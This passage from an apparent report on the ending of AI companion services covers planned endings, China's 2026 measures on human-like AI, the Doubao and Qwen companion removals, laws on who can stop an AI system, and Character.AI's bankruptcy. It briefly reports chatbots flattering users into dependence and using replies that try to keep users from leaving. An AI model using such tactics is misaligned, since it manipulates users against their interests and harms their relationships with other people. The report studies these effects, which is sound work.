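The experiments on robots' pleas and chatbots' farewells suggest that removing such appeals would make a difference, and the Flourish app already omits them. But a user can love a companion that never makes such appeals, so much of the bond would remain.

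Some developers have written rules about users' attachment to their models. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec telling its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

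These documents describe how a model should behave but don't measure the effects on users. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is some evidence that such rules could work, because versions of the model that avoided a relationship produced less attachment without seeming less helpful. However, the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, and a model trained on written rules may not follow them as reliably.

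### Planned endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major platform that had deliberately designed how a companion should end, so they proposed four principles and built a prototype to illustrate each.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Closure instead of ambiguous loss | A cloud-shaped companion with a limited life that the user knows about from the start |
| Restoration instead of rumination | A companion that helps the user work towards goals in her life with other people |
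| Practice instead of artificial intimacy | Role-play with clear limits, labelled as fiction |
| Relatedness instead of dependency | An ending that leaves the user with lasting social skills |

A loss is ambiguous when the one lost is neither fully present nor fully gone, as when a companion still answers to its old name after an update but seems like a stranger. The designs draw on a theory that people recover from grief by alternating between facing the loss and attending to the rest of their lives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues were wary of another approach, in which mourners maintain the bond through mementos, because it might leave users dwelling on the companion.

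The principles draw on Reddit posts and theories of human grief, and the prototypes are meant as a starting point for discussion. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, which seems to favour planned endings. But those users may have left because they were ready, and a fixed date might not bring the same closure to someone who was not. Knox and colleagues expect that users who have bonded with a companion might object vehemently to its programmed death.

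Some users have designed their own endings. The column on 凤凰网 gives examples from Jaime Banks's study of 58 Soulmate users. One user wrote a final scene in which they and their companion held hands on a sofa until the servers shut down. Others told the companion what was about to happen, or withdrew from it in advance. A company could offer several such endings, since people evidently wanted different things.

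A built-in end date would also change the overseer's decision, because the companion would stop unless somebody chose to extend it. But a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to set a date on which its most devoted customers will leave.

### China's rules on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with users. The measures took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they do not cover most office agents. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

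The full text is available in Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), from the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. The table compares four of its main requirements with evidence from earlier sections.

| Requirement | Evidence on the problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Do not flatter users into dependence that damages their human relationships | In experiments, flattering chatbots made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a relationship |
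| End the session promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the chat | Replies that tried to hold people back kept them in the chat longer |
| Remind users who seem dependent that they are talking to AI, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Teenagers felt guilty about neglecting companions that they knew were artificial, so reminders may do little |
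| Announce the end of a service in advance or, if that is impossible, promptly | Companies that gave notice have sometimes held firm and sometimes backed down |

The evidence is strongest for the rule on leaving, which bans a tactic that researchers have shown to work. But they ran their experiments outside China, and the results don't show whether Chinese providers obey the rule or whether their users have become less dependent.

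The measures also ban virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18, and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use other human-like services. Providers must let users copy and delete their chat histories. A provider with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 active each month, must carry out a safety assessment that covers how it has handled complaints.

Chen (2026) quotes a law school dean in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The dean expects the measures to push companies away from immersive products that are hard to put down. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures define key terms poorly, leave it unclear which companies they regulate and use too simple a test of who is vulnerable. They want the test to also consider a user's mental state. This makes sense, because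 an adult in crisis may need more protection from an AI companion than a contented seventeen-year-old does.

### The removals of July 2026

The measures do not ban companions for adults, but on the day they took effect, the companies behind two of China's largest chatbots withdrew companions for everyone. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Alibaba shut down Qwen's companions immediately. ByteDance stopped the conversations on Doubao but gave users until 15 October to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it deleted them.

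The platforms may have gone further than the measures required because the ban on encouraging dependence is vague. The measures themselves set fines of at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for an app with 382 million monthly users, but regulators can also order a provider to end the service. Companions were only one feature of Doubao, so removing them probably did ByteDance little harm, while users bore most of the loss. ByteDance may therefore have removed them too early.

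凤凰网 describes a graduate student, Xiaojing, who saw the shutdown announcement on 3 July and immediately tried to move the companion she had talked to for 673 days. She could not transfer the chats because someone else had created the character. Advance notice did not reach everyone. Another user, Zhan Wei, had been arranging a relative's affairs after a death when she went to her companion for comfort, three days after the shutdown, and found that she could no longer open the chat.

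Users posted their conversations online, gave the replacement app bad reviews and filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer websites, and some sued. Many denied being emotionally dependent and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property", a strategy much like that of the campaigners for ChatGPT's Standard Voice. By 14 August neither platform had replied publicly.

The deletion date did not change either. When it arrived in mid-October, Doubao's users were still going to lose the ability to view or recover their characters, according to the column on 凤凰网. Some had rebuilt a character in Maoxiang or elsewhere and found that its voice, reasoning and memory were different. OpenAI had been free to reverse its decision on GPT-4o, and restored the model within days of a protest. A company that can point to a new regulation has less freedom to reverse a decision and can let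 the government take some of the blame.

It is unclear whether the removals left users better off. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said she became addicted to it and that it made her cling to the past. When Doubao removed it, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of him on a third platform.

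Another user said her companion had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. These interviews took place in the first weeks after the removals, when grief was probably at its worst. To judge the policy, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who kept their companions.

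### Who may order a shutdown and who may contest it

Perez examined forty laws, policies and other documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

China's measures are clearer than most about who can order a service to end. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must restrict or suspend its service. App stores must act against apps that break the rules, removing them if necessary. Regulators can order a provider to stop its service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation. Users can appeal to the provider, which must answer within a stated time, but the measures give users no right to keep a companion. The measures also do not set out how a provider can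 challenge an order, though other Chinese law may allow it.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A user injured by a violation can sue for damages and an injunction, so a judge could in effect take a companion offline until its operator complied. The law gives the companion's other users no formal part in the case.

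New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, lets the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. State laws like this one are the closest the United States has to a legal power to shut down an AI companion. Perez finds no AI-specific rule in the country that directly gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, and that organisations using one suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name companion chatbots. Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may run again. Data protection law has been more useful so far. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika,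 to stop processing Italian users' data. A company can challenge such an order in court.

The American government has also used export controls, which were written for another purpose, to restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm, but it complied. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so the case shows little about how people would react to suddenly losing a model they had used for years.

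Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody had stopped the system. This probably understates how often stops succeed, because a system that someone stops in time may never cause an incident to report. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic or social harm mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means. Companion apps seem closer to the informational and social cases, so clearer legal authority could help.

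People with the authority and the means to stop a machine may still fail to do it. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. They were allowed to stop the escalator and had no affection for it. A law that appoints someone to shut down an AI companion would also have to make that person responsible for acting.

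### An ending with no safety decision

A companion may also end because its company runs out of money. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. About 12 million people still used it each month. Lawsuits and investigations over harm to children had added to its costs, but nobody had decided to switch the companions off after weighing their danger against the harm of losing them.

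Users' strong attachment may even have worsened the company's finances. The column on 凤凰网 argues that the people who love a companion most tend to have the longest conversations, which take the most computing power, but are not necessarily the most able to pay. A company in this position can have millions of devoted users and still be unable to cover the cost of serving them.

*What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a court filing in which the company said it did not believe its users were creditors. If the court agreed, an attached user would have no claim to a companion in the bankruptcy, however long they had been together. The company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could export their chats, but the company warned on its help pages that this might take three or four weeks. If a platform closed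 with two weeks' notice, as OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o, an export that slow would arrive too late.

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million and would keep it running. Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not pass to the buyer. A judge still had to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

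The sale that would keep the companions running would also give a new owner years of intimate conversations. The News International reports that 42 state attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy promises. An earlier group of attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions, including that users could delete their data before a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of the nine in the company's 48-page draft contract. Users who want privacy may need different things from the court than users who want their companion to survive, because a character may no longer seem the same without its chat history.

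Bankruptcy could also end a developer's promise to preserve old models. Anthropic has committed to keeping model weights for as long as the company exists, so its commitment could lapse just when users had no other way to get the models. To make such a commitment last longer, a developer would have to place the weights with an independent body in advance and decide who could restart them, including what should happen to a model withdrawn for being dangerous.
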